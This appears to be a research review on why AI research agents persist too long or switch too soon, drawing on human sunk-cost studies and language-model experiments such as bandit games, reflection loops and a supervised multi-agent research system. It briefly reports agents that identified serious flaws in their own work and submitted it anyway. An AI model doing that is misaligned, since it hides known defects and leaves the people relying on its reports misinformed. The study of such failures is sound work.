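Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students whether an airline should spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar cannot detect. A competitor had already begun selling a faster and cheaper one. In one version, the project had a $10 million budget and was 90% complete, while in another, an employee had just suggested the idea. Arkes and Blumer also varied whether students imagined themselves as the airline's president or read about a company called Acme.

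| Who decides | Project 90% complete | Nothing spent yet |
|---|---|---|
| "You", as president | 85% would spend (41 of 48) | 17% would spend (10 of 60) |
| Acme | 64% would spend (37 of 58) | 5% would spend (2 of 37) |

Earlier spending had a large effect even when the company and the decision were someone else's, so self-justification cannot be the whole explanation. Earlier spending also made people more optimistic. Students put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average when the project was 90% complete, and at 34% when the airline had spent nothing.

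A weakness of the plane scenario is that spending and progress go together. A nearly finished plane may be more likely to fly than one that has only been suggested, and some people may like to finish things. Arkes and Blumer's other experiments avoid this problem. In one, students had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of the 61 students, 33 still chose the $100 trip.

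Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which they randomly gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while those with either discount used about 3.3. The difference disappeared over the last five plays. The experiment is well known, but its evidence is limited, because each group had fewer than 20 people and the differences were significant only in a one-tailed test.

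Arkes and Blumer argue that people let sunk costs influence their choices to avoid appearing wasteful. They asked students to imagine they had cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, but were only hungry enough to eat one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only two chose the $3 one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of Arkes's later work on this idea, reproduced the results of two of three studies.

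Their other explanation comes from prospect theory, in which each extra loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a loss of *x* feels as bad as the square root of *x*. Travelling to a game through a snowstorm is a loss of 16, which feels like −4. If the game is worth +4, someone with a free ticket would not care whether they went. Someone who paid 9 for the ticket feels −3 if they stay at home. If they go, the combined loss of 25 feels like −5 and the game brings the total to −1, so they go even though the ticket money is gone either way.

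Experiments with real stakes have found smaller effects, or none. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people earn a lottery by working, then offered them a clearly better one. 23% kept the lottery they had earned, and people's tendency to overvalue what they own explained only about a third of this. But Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that a series of direct replications failed to confirm an earlier finding that people stick with a choice because it took more mental work. This result is more relevant to AI agents, which mostly spend effort and computing time.

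### When persistence is reasonable

Some of the behaviour in these experiments may not be a mistake. Bilalić and colleagues point out that letting the first idea guide attention allows a quick response in familiar situations, where that idea is usually good enough. An agent that starts with a standard method often benefits in the same way.

Persistence can also be sensible. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, since the next one could be close. Other researchers had made this argument about experiments in which people suffer small losses while pursuing a goal, and Arkes and Blumer accept it. Whether it applies depends on whether success becomes more likely as time passes. That may be true of a training run that is still improving, but in the earlier worked example on switching, each failed test made an approach look worse.

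Unclear feedback is another good reason to persist. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people repeatedly decide how much to spend on marketing a software product. Some first received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, and then everyone received bad news. Only those who had received ambiguous feedback increased their spending. This is roughly consistent with the switching rule for weak tests, but weak tests do not justify spending more than before unless the extra money is likely to produce a clearer answer.

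People may also persist when it harms the project because they gain from looking committed. In experiments, observers have trusted decision makers with more money after seeing them stick with a failing course of action. None of this explains why some participants kept the worse lottery, since they knew they could have had a better one at no cost.

### What helps people change course

In 2009, Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod pooled 117 studies and found that, overall, taking a break helps people who are stuck on a problem, although the size of the benefit depends on the kind of problem. One explanation is that people forget a misleading idea that was holding them back while they do something else.

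General warnings have a poor record. Luchins tried telling people to pay more attention, among other changes, but most attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had failed, according to an early paper on the water-jar experiments excerpted by Psychology Software Tools. Specific warnings can work better. Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg found in 2005 that people copied an example less when its picture came with an instruction to avoid its problematic parts. Someone has to know what is wrong with the example to give such a warning, and on an open research problem, perhaps nobody does yet.

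Teaching people about sunk costs did not help them avoid the fallacy in Arkes and Blumer's study. On the ski-trip question, 33% of students whose economics course had covered sunk costs that term chose the more expensive trip, compared with 36% of psychology students who had never taken economics. Similarly, an agent that can define the sunk-cost fallacy may still commit it.

Planning when to reconsider looks more promising. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger et al., 2017), people decided in advance to think carefully at a critical point. This made them less likely to stick with a failing course of action in three experiments, one using a standard escalation task and two based on poker. Because people planned only to think carefully, not to quit, the same plan might also keep them from rejecting a good idea too hastily, though the experiments tested only failing courses of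 action.

Handing the decision to someone else removes the need to defend the first choice. Earlier research found that new decision makers escalate less, but *Vicarious entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) found that they can still escalate if they feel a connection to the person who made the first choice. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) tested handovers in a working organisation and found that they helped only under some conditions. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, reports that a 2022 replication also had mixed results.

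*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people who make a choice usually prefer it more strongly, and that this preference, rather than responsibility itself, accounts for their persistence. People who preferred the option but had not chosen it themselves invested about as much. Handing the decision to someone new may therefore not help, since a new decision maker who likes the old plan would probably continue it.

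Another common recommendation is to hold people accountable for how they reach a decision. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a 2021 replication that failed to reproduce the original benefit, even though it kept the materials and procedure as close to the original as possible.

### What each explanation predicts for an agent

These explanations make different predictions, which researchers can test by changing one condition and leaving the rest of the task alone:

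| Explanation | Prediction for an agent | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar method directs attention | It misses a better method while a familiar one works fairly well | Rule out the familiar method |
| People copy examples | It keeps features of the starting code or its own first draft, including flaws | Hide the example or name its flaws |
| People justify their own choices | It persists longer with a plan it chose than with the same plan from someone else | Give the decision to another agent |
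| People persist with what they prefer | It persists with any plan it rates highly, whoever chose it | Use a judge with different preferences |
| People avoid waste | It persists longer after spending more, even if the evidence is the same | Hide past spending and show only what remains |
| Feedback is ambiguous | It persists longer when its tests are noisy or insensitive | Improve the tests |

Some earlier results fit the first row. In PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, a familiar method that raised scores. In ResearchGym, however, GPT-5 kept adjusting continual-learning methods that scored far below the baseline. The chess results suggest that an expert would have looked for another method after such an obvious failure. GPT-5 may have had no other method in mind, like Luchins's participants, or it may not have recognised that its methods had clearly failed.

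Self-justification seems the least likely explanation for an agent's persistence, because an agent has no career or reputation to protect. But a language model learns from text written by people who do, and it could reproduce their habits without sharing their motives. Agents also write out their reasons before many decisions, much as Staw's participants wrote a justification, and those reasons stay in the context. The experiments on language models covered next test whether a model treats its own earlier choice differently from someone else's.

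Handing the decision to another agent could also work less well than handing it to another person. Two copies of a model are likely to prefer the same approaches, so the second may continue the plan even if it has no commitment to the first copy's decision. A different model, or a copy that sees the raw results without the first agent's conclusions, would test the idea better.

Another important difference is that people forget a failed idea during a break, while an agent's failed attempts remain in its context until something removes them. The agent could then copy features of its old code into each new version, as Jansson and Smith's participants did with the example they were shown. The record of failed attempts could instead help the agent switch, because it contains all the evidence against the approach. Clearing the context is the closest equivalent to a break, and a later section covers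 tests of it.

None of these human effects explains why an agent would abandon a good idea too early. In the shadow evaluations, Claude Opus 4.8 dropped its most ambitious hypotheses after small tests. Escalation and sunk costs would have made it keep them, so these two effects could at most explain why it later stuck with its negative findings.

Human experts make these errors too, as the chess players did, so the experts in RE-Bench and TasteVal may also have stayed with some methods too long. Someone who switched at the right moments might have scored higher.

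## Experiments on language models: exploration, commitment and switching

In a small game with known odds, researchers can tell whether a model switched too early or too late. They can also test whether the explanations for human persistence apply to models by changing one part of a model's history and seeing whether its next choice changes.

### Choosing between buttons

The standard game for studying exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and each arm gives a reward with a fixed probability unknown to the player. The player sees only the result of the arm it chose. It may miss some rewards by trying other arms, but it has no other way to find out whether one of them is better.

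*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a game with five buttons. The best button paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. In each round, the model saw the results so far and picked a button.

GPT-4 did best of the three models, but with the simplest prompt it often stopped pressing the best button early and never returned to it. This happened in more than 60% of 20 games of 500 rounds each. Extra rounds could not have helped, because the model was no longer collecting evidence about that button.

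A greedy rule, which tries each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average, fails in the same way. The best button gives no reward on its first press 40% of the time. When that happens, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the other four buttons has given a reward. The rule then picks a rewarded button and never returns to the best one, because the best button's average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. This happens in about 35% of games. The same error can look like premature abandonment or fixation, depending on whether an observer sees only the start of the game or only the rest.

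The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, avoids the problem by adding a bonus to the average of any button the player has rarely tried. In 100-round games, UCB ignored the best button throughout the second half in only 2% of games, compared with 48% for the greedy rule. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt did so in five of its ten games.

In experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, GPT-4 explored well in only one set-up, where the prompt hinted that it should explore, gave it each button's average instead of a raw list of results, and reminded it to reason step by step. In 40 games of 200 rounds, it ignored the best button throughout the second half in 3% of games, compared with 12% when it got the raw list. When asked for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, GPT-4 explored too much and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

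Some newer models also explore too little. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple strategies beat language models on all of its search tasks, whatever the budget. In one task, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden function. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, often settled on a lower peak early and spent most of its remaining queries near it.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026), which tested Qwen3 and Gemini models, concludes that a model's associations with the names of the options bias its exploration. Research methods also have names and reputations, so an agent may favour a well-known method before it has any results. That will often be sensible, but it could also make the agent slow to believe evidence against the method.

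### Training models to explore

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines the causes of poor exploration in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. In a bandit task with ten arms and 50 rounds, the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 6.5 of the arms on average, and the 2-billion version tried four. The models tried hardly any new arms after the tenth round.

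The smallest model also repeated its earlier choices. When one arm appeared many times in the context, the model chose it 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The largest model did this only 14% of the time, but it still favored the best arm it had tried over any untried one.

Ignorance of a better strategy does not fully explain this behaviour. When asked to calculate the UCB values before choosing, the largest model correctly identified the arm with the highest value 87% of the time. Even then, it chose the best of the arms it had already tried more often (58%) than the arm with the highest calculated value (21%). Similarly, in the study of 800 research runs, agents often identified a serious flaw in their work and submitted the work anyway.

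Schmied and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for higher payouts. This increased the share of arms that the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for choosing untried arms during training raised the share from 50% to 70%. Training also reduced the copying of frequent choices, though much of it remained when an arm had appeared many times.

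The simplest remedy, making the model try every arm once at the start, helped most, and with it the largest version almost matched UCB. That version could use the evidence once it had it, but did not seek it out on its own. A scaffold that requires several different first drafts helps a research agent in a similar way, except that no one can give the agent a complete list of approaches to try.

### Leaving a good line of reasoning too soon

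Models can also switch approaches too often. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied early reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. When these models got a hard problem wrong, they had often jumped between strategies, using words such as "alternatively". Wang and colleagues use the term "underthinking" for dropping a promising line of reasoning before following it through.

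Their measure applies only to wrong answers:

U = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (1 − Fᵢ ÷ Tᵢ)

Here N is the number of wrong answers, Tᵢ is the length of answer *i* in tokens, and Fᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first promising thought. An answer with no promising thought adds nothing to the total. In one answer of 7,681 tokens, the first thought was promising and ended after 411 tokens, so about 95% of the answer came after the model had left it.

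Wang and colleagues found at least one promising thought in more than 70% of wrong answers, but this figure may be much too high. They gave two language models the correct answer, had them judge each thought, and counted a thought as promising if either model was confident. In a check, this method wrongly approved 18% of incorrect thoughts. If such mistakes are independent, an answer made up of seven incorrect thoughts has a 75% chance of containing at least one that the method approves.

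Their experiment on discouraging switches is better evidence. While the model was writing the first 600 tokens of a thought, they made words that signal a switch about 20 times less likely relative to other words. These are the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words per answer | Switching words with penalty |
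|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose for all three models, so some of the switches were premature. But the gains were not proportional to the number of switches removed. DeepSeek-R1 used less than half as many switching words as before and gained one percentage point, while QwQ used only slightly fewer and gained almost six. Most of DeepSeek-R1's switches may have been harmless, or even useful. *SmartSwitch* (2025), a follow-up on the same problem, also stresses that switching is not bad in itself.

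Simply instructing DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea did not help. It used slightly fewer switching words, and its accuracy fell to 72.4%.

Leaving a line of reasoning also differs from leaving a research approach, because a model can often tell whether a mathematical idea works by thinking about it for longer, whereas a research agent may need to run a new experiment. A penalty on switching would also discourage agents from leaving bad approaches, so an agent that gave up too early could start persisting for too long.

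### Mistakes that stay in the context

A model's own history can affect its later work even when the task involves no choices. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired many common words with numbers. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B's first answers were almost always right, but its accuracy on each turn declined as the run went on. Within 15 turns, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, about half would still be free of errors after 69 turns.

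To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. When these were all correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors there were, the worse the models did. The researchers scored only whether the model added correctly to its previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make a later answer wrong. They call the effect "self-conditioning" and suspect it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way.

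Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The set-up also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and they did not refer back to their old answers. A research agent has to refer back to its earlier results, so it may still have the problem.

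Sinha and colleagues also looked for similar behaviour in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that it contributed to about 20% of failures on one benchmark and 48% on another, though they had to judge this by reading the runs. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) provides stronger evidence from an experiment that added failed steps to agents' histories, or removed them, in a text simulation of household tasks. Agents did worse on later steps when the failures were left in, and the longer context did not fully explain the effect.

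Imitation could cause agents both to make further mistakes and to stick with a failing approach, which are different problems. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that agents treat their own earlier replies as examples to copy, and do so more strongly in a long context than in a short one, even when the situation is identical. An agent that has tried ten variations of one method therefore has ten examples of that method to copy.

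### Sunk costs in agents that search

The newest test of sunk costs, in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), uses agents that search for information. Xiao and Yu wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and organisations. To answer a question, the agent had to follow a chain of four documents. A second chain looked relevant but did not lead to the answer.

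Before the agent began, they filled its context with ten steps that it had supposedly already taken. These steps either followed the dead end or looked up unrelated documents, and the two histories were about the same length. The agent then had 12 actions of its own. Xiao and Yu counted a switch if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain:

| Model | Switched after unrelated history | Switched after dead-end history |
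|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 24% |

The dead-end history reduced switching in eight of the nine models tested, but most of them still switched in the great majority of cases. Sunk cost does not fully explain the effect, because the dead-end history, unlike the unrelated one, gave the agent a plausible lead, and the prompt told the agent to continue from where it had left off. A sunk-cost effect should also grow with the number of steps already taken, but Qwen3-Next's switching rate had already dropped a lot after two steps, and the other models' rates changed little or not at all as the history grew.

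Xiao and Yu also tested self-justification by describing the same work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in any of the ten models they compared. This suggests that handing an agent's notes to a new agent will not help much if the notes still lead it towards the failing approach.

A wrong suggestion had a much larger effect on some models. When the user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points. It found evidence for the right answer 41 points less often, possibly because it included the suggested name in its searches. The chess players who kept looking at squares relevant to their first idea made a similar mistake. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. When the agents made the first guess themselves, the effects were smaller and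 less consistent.

### Escalation, and the problem of famous experiments

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini Staw's investment scenario, in which a company divides $20 million between two divisions. o4-mini gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had originally chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if someone else had. The difference is small and in the opposite direction from Staw's finding that people invest more in a failing division they chose themselves.

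The model behaved very differently in other versions of the experiment. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated 99% of the time, compared with 46% when one copy only advised the other. In another version, o4-mini played an executive who had supported the failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave that division 69% of the money on average. Because the role included personal reasons to invest, this may show only that the model followed the role well.

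Barkett and colleagues kept many details of Staw's original case, including its dates, so o4-mini may have recognised the experiment from its training data. A model that recognises the experiment could reproduce the famous human result or give the answer textbooks call rational.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic experiments on language models in their textbook form and in a new form with invented details, with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. In a well-known test of conformity, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed a group's obviously wrong answer 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it did not. Llama 3.3 70B, told to play an agreeable person and given the experiment's name, conformed 46% of the time on the textbook version and 4% on the new one.

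Sunk costs had almost no effect on gpt-oss-120B in any version, so memorised test items are unlikely to explain the result. However, the test may have been too easy, because the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. A research agent is seldom told this so clearly and has to work it out from its results.

Models persist more in a game where they have to judge progress for themselves. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a task that psychologists designed to study why people stick with goals they should abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do. GPT-5 persisted more and completed fewer goals than people on average, although it was just as good at picking the best option when it switched.

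### Familiar methods and changing rules

There is less evidence in models for the Einstellung effect, which is being unable to drop a method after practising it. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) used puzzles from the quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort clues into groups and some clues seem to fit the wrong group. These puzzles test whether a model is misled by clues, not whether it can drop a practised method.

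*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) came closer to the original idea by testing GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on new mathematics problems after giving them worked examples. The examples improved the models' performance but did not change how many steps they took. The models still used several steps where people need only one, which the paper describes as a sign of a mental set. But a model may write extra steps because that makes it more accurate. A convincing test would need problems like Luchins's, where the practised method fails and an easy alternative exists.

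On design tasks, *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models repeatedly return to familiar kinds of solution. The test generates new design briefs, so models cannot recall answers to old ones. Prompts that asked for unconventional ideas or included surprising keywords made the answers somewhat more novel, but they still resembled each other. The results show a narrow range of ideas, which is not quite the same as copying an example's flaws.

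*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model could become fixated on its first idea because each new word depends on the text so far. For example, if the first fitness product it lists tracks the user's progress, later products may do so too. The model's ideas were more varied when it wrote short titles first, changed them until they differed, and only then developed them. A research agent could do the same with its plans before it writes any code.

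Other researchers have given models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number, learns the rule by being told whether each match is right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that text-based models did much worse than people and kept applying old rules even after many turns under a new one. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) found that models that can see the cards adapted about as well as people. Both studies predate the current models, and the different formats may explain some of the disagreement.

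The card test can also detect switching too soon. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats a rule as learned after three correct answers in a row, then counts the mistakes a model makes while the rule is still in force. Most of the other experiments measure either switching too soon or persisting too long, but not both.

### Can one cause produce both errors?

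The bandit games show that trusting a few noisy results too much can cause both fixation and premature abandonment. A player that does this will drop a good option after bad luck, then stay with a worse one because it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 followed this pattern in the shadow evaluations.

If noisy tests are the cause, clearer tests should reduce both errors. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran an easier game with four buttons, in which the best button gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. Most of their GPT-4 set-ups no longer abandoned the best button. The first round of presses misleads the greedy rule 14% of the time in this game, down from 35% in the harder one. The easier game also had one fewer button, but most of that drop comes from the wider gap between the best button's reward rate and the others'.

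Other causes produce only one of the errors. Imitating earlier steps leads to fixation, and a habit of writing "alternatively" leads to premature switching.

The exact failure rates from these games probably do not carry over to research runs. Many of the models were small or are now out of date, and pressing a button takes almost no effort. Unlike a button, a research approach also often gets better with practice. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), which used a game with only two arms, calls for tests in which the payoffs change over time. The effects of dead ends and failed steps in the context are more likely to carry over, because researchers found them in agents that were using tools or acting in a simulated environment. But those runs were short, and a research agent's context may contain hundreds of its own earlier steps.

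## Tests of reflection, self-critique and imposed commitment

Late in a run, an agent's context may contain plenty of evidence that its approach is failing, but nothing in the basic loop makes the agent stop and consider it. A reflection step makes the model assess its own work and write down what to change before it continues. Some scaffolds also restrict the agent's choice by holding it to one direction for a minimum time.

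### How a reflection loop works

The best-known version comes from *Reflexion* (2023) and has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. The environment returns feedback, which may be only a number, or a pass or fail.
3. The model turns the feedback into a short written lesson about what went wrong and what to try next.
4. The scaffold adds the lesson to the context, and the agent attempts the task again.

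The model's weights stay the same, so the agent can improve only through what it has written. Over 12 rounds, using its own writing raised the agent's success rate on AlfWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, by 22 percentage points. Results also improved by 20% on questions that require several facts and by up to 11% on short Python programs.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) rebuilds the loop with a memory of at most three plans. An evaluator scores the agent's record after each action, and the model writes a new plan if the score is zero. Once the memory is full, each new plan replaces the oldest, so after a fourth failure the agent no longer has the plan it wrote after the first and could repeat that mistake.

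In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model writes a draft, then repeatedly criticises and revises it without feedback from the environment until it meets a stopping condition. The method uses three prompts and no extra training. In one example, the model makes a dull reply about table tennis more engaging, and in another it makes a program more efficient. A model can often spot such weaknesses by rereading the draft, but it is much harder to see from a research plan that the idea behind it is wrong.

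### Why self-criticism can make things worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could correct their own answers without outside feedback. The models struggled to fix their reasoning, and their results sometimes got worse.

A reviewer can do harm even if it is right more often than wrong. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. On review, it fixes 20% of its wrong answers, which adds 6 percentage points, but spoils 10% of its right ones, which subtracts 7, so accuracy drops to 69%. Similarly, if most of an agent's research directions are sound, a fairly good reviewer that keeps proposing pivots could make its results worse.

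The opposite problem is a reviewer that never revises its judgment, which *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) calls "Degeneration-of-Thought". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that once a model is confident in a direction, reflecting on it can reinforce that confidence even when the direction is wrong.

The 2023 paper's remedy was to have two agents argue opposite sides while a third judged. With this set-up, GPT-3.5-Turbo could outperform GPT-4 on a translation test. Debate worked well only with a modest level of disagreement and a flexible stopping point, and it took longer than ordinary reflection. The judge could also be unfair when the debaters ran on different models.

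Debate does not seem to reduce overconfidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used debates that only one side could win, so the two sides' chances had to add up to 100%. Yet both sides expressed high confidence in winning, which rose as the debate went on despite the opposing arguments. The paper warns that coding agents may likewise fail to recognise when their approach is weakening. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor signal for when to pivot.

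Later work is more encouraging about small errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in models' partly written reasoning. A range of open-weight models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, corrected the mistakes, sometimes explicitly and sometimes without comment.

This conflicts with the 2023 result less than it might seem to, because these models caught mistakes while still working on an answer, whereas Huang and colleagues asked models to revise answers they had already given. Models may also spot planted mistakes more easily than their own, because whatever made a wrong step look convincing the first time can do so again on rereading. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) still describes a "blind spot" in models' self-correction. The study of 800 research runs found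 that an agent that catches an error may not act on it.

### Learning from notes on a board game

Reflection should work better when an agent can repeat a task and see its score each time. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this in July with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game obscure enough that models probably had not learned it in training. Players explore a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part of the game Epoch AI used.

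Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played 30 games. They could keep notes and were told that only the last six games would count, so they could use the first 24 to experiment. None improved, and all three finished far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 objectives.

The agents experimented surprisingly little. Before each game, a player chooses a deck of cards, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Epoch AI grouped the decks into 32 broad types. Each model it examined used its favourite type in at least half of its practice games, and some used nothing else. Newer models did not explore more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8. This is stronger evidence of too little exploration than most research logs provide, because a bad practice game carried no penalty.

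They also kept making the same tactical mistake, which was taking too much fatigue. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Their days lasted about 7.7 rounds, while an expert's last about 15.

Epoch AI tested whether poor notes were to blame by giving the models a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. With the guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but still fell well short of the expert. Better lessons helped, but the models also had trouble applying them. A later guide with more specific, step-by-step instructions had a larger effect.

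The July result is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares runs of ten games, eight of them for practice, with runs of two games and no practice. At first, practice brought no measurable gain, or even a loss. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five extra objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games. People may have an advantage in the comparison with AI, because Epoch AI measured their progress from early games that they knew would not count.

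Better notes are a likely reason for the gain. When Generality Labs audited the benchmark in July, it found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models take better notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model recording rules, objects and unfinished plans in a compact code of its own while playing unfamiliar games. But Epoch AI did not test the models without notes, because the models have to compact their context several times in each game. The experiment therefore shows that practice helped, but not how much of the gain came from written lessons.

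Models still tended to repeat the same strategies, so in September Epoch AI added a version in which up to four subagents can play at once. GPT-6 Astra did make a breakthrough on its own by working out how to exploit one very powerful card. Earlier models had used the card without seeing its potential. Epoch AI then banned the card so that the benchmark would measure more than one trick.

### Station's Supervisor and Meta Reflection

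*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, by Wenyu Du and Stephen Chung, tests reflection in open-ended research, where agents have no score to reflect on. Six agents in the Station research environment choose their own topics, send experiments to a coding assistant and read each other's papers. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. A run lasts 300 "ticks", and every agent gets one turn per tick.

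Du and Chung took three research questions from papers selected for talks at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and hid the answers. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items and counted how many appeared, with evidence, in reports on the agents' work. Station recovered 62.7% of the items on average, compared with 20.6% for the best competing system.

They were worried that agents would drop hard questions for easier ones, so they added two mechanisms. The first is a Supervisor, a GPT-5.5 agent that stops doing its own research and holds the others to their plans. Each agent submits a proposal and commits to it for at least 60 ticks. If an agent tries to abandon its proposal earlier because of bugs or negative results, the Supervisor tells it to debug, investigate further or try the same idea another way. The Supervisor allows an early pivot only when continuing is impossible,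 for example because an essential software package is missing.

The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each agent stop every 50 ticks and review its work from the point of view of an outside human expert. GPT-5.5 writes the review even for agents that normally run on other models, because Du and Chung had found GPT models more rigorous and neutral. The reviewing model reads the agent's past dialogue, so it lacks the fresh context an outsider would have.

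The system picks each review's topic at random from eleven prompts. Some check for premature abandonment, such as writing off a whole class of methods because of a single run. Others check for fixation, such as repeatedly changing random seeds or settings on the same method. Another warns against spending too long trying to prove that an unpromising method cannot work, much as Opus 4.8 did in the shadow evaluations.

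If the eleven prompts are equally likely, an agent that reflects three times has a 25% chance of getting the one about when to pivot. Even if a review recommends a new direction, the Supervisor may refuse it.

### What happened without them

Du and Chung removed both mechanisms on one of the three tasks, in which agents had to determine whether a game-playing AI plans ahead when solving box-pushing puzzles. Without them, agents recovered 57.9% of the paper's eleven findings on average instead of 75.8%, a difference of about two findings. Their projects lasted 55.5 ticks on average instead of 67.0.

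The biggest loss was in experiments that changed the AI's internal plans to see whether its behaviour changed too. These experiments build on earlier results, so agents that move on too soon are likely to miss them. The loss supports the idea that the mechanisms helped agents follow their work through.

But because Du and Chung removed the two mechanisms together, the result does not show which one mattered. It also comes from a single task, with three runs with the mechanisms and three without. Removing Meta Reflection also removed GPT-5.5's advice, which most of the agents would not otherwise have had. They may have benefited more from a second opinion than from stopping to reflect. However, Station did better with the Supervisor even though having one left one fewer agent to run experiments.

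Most of Station's lead over other systems must come from something other than these two mechanisms. Without either one, Station still recovered three times as many findings on this task as the best competitor, which recovered 19.2%.

The longer projects are weak evidence of better judgement, since the Supervisor required agents to stay on a project for 60 ticks. Without that rule, projects lasted 55.5 ticks on average, so agents were not constantly changing direction, although the average could come from a mix of very short and very long projects. The measure also counts a project as finished when the agent leaves Station or the run ends, so some short projects were not abandoned.

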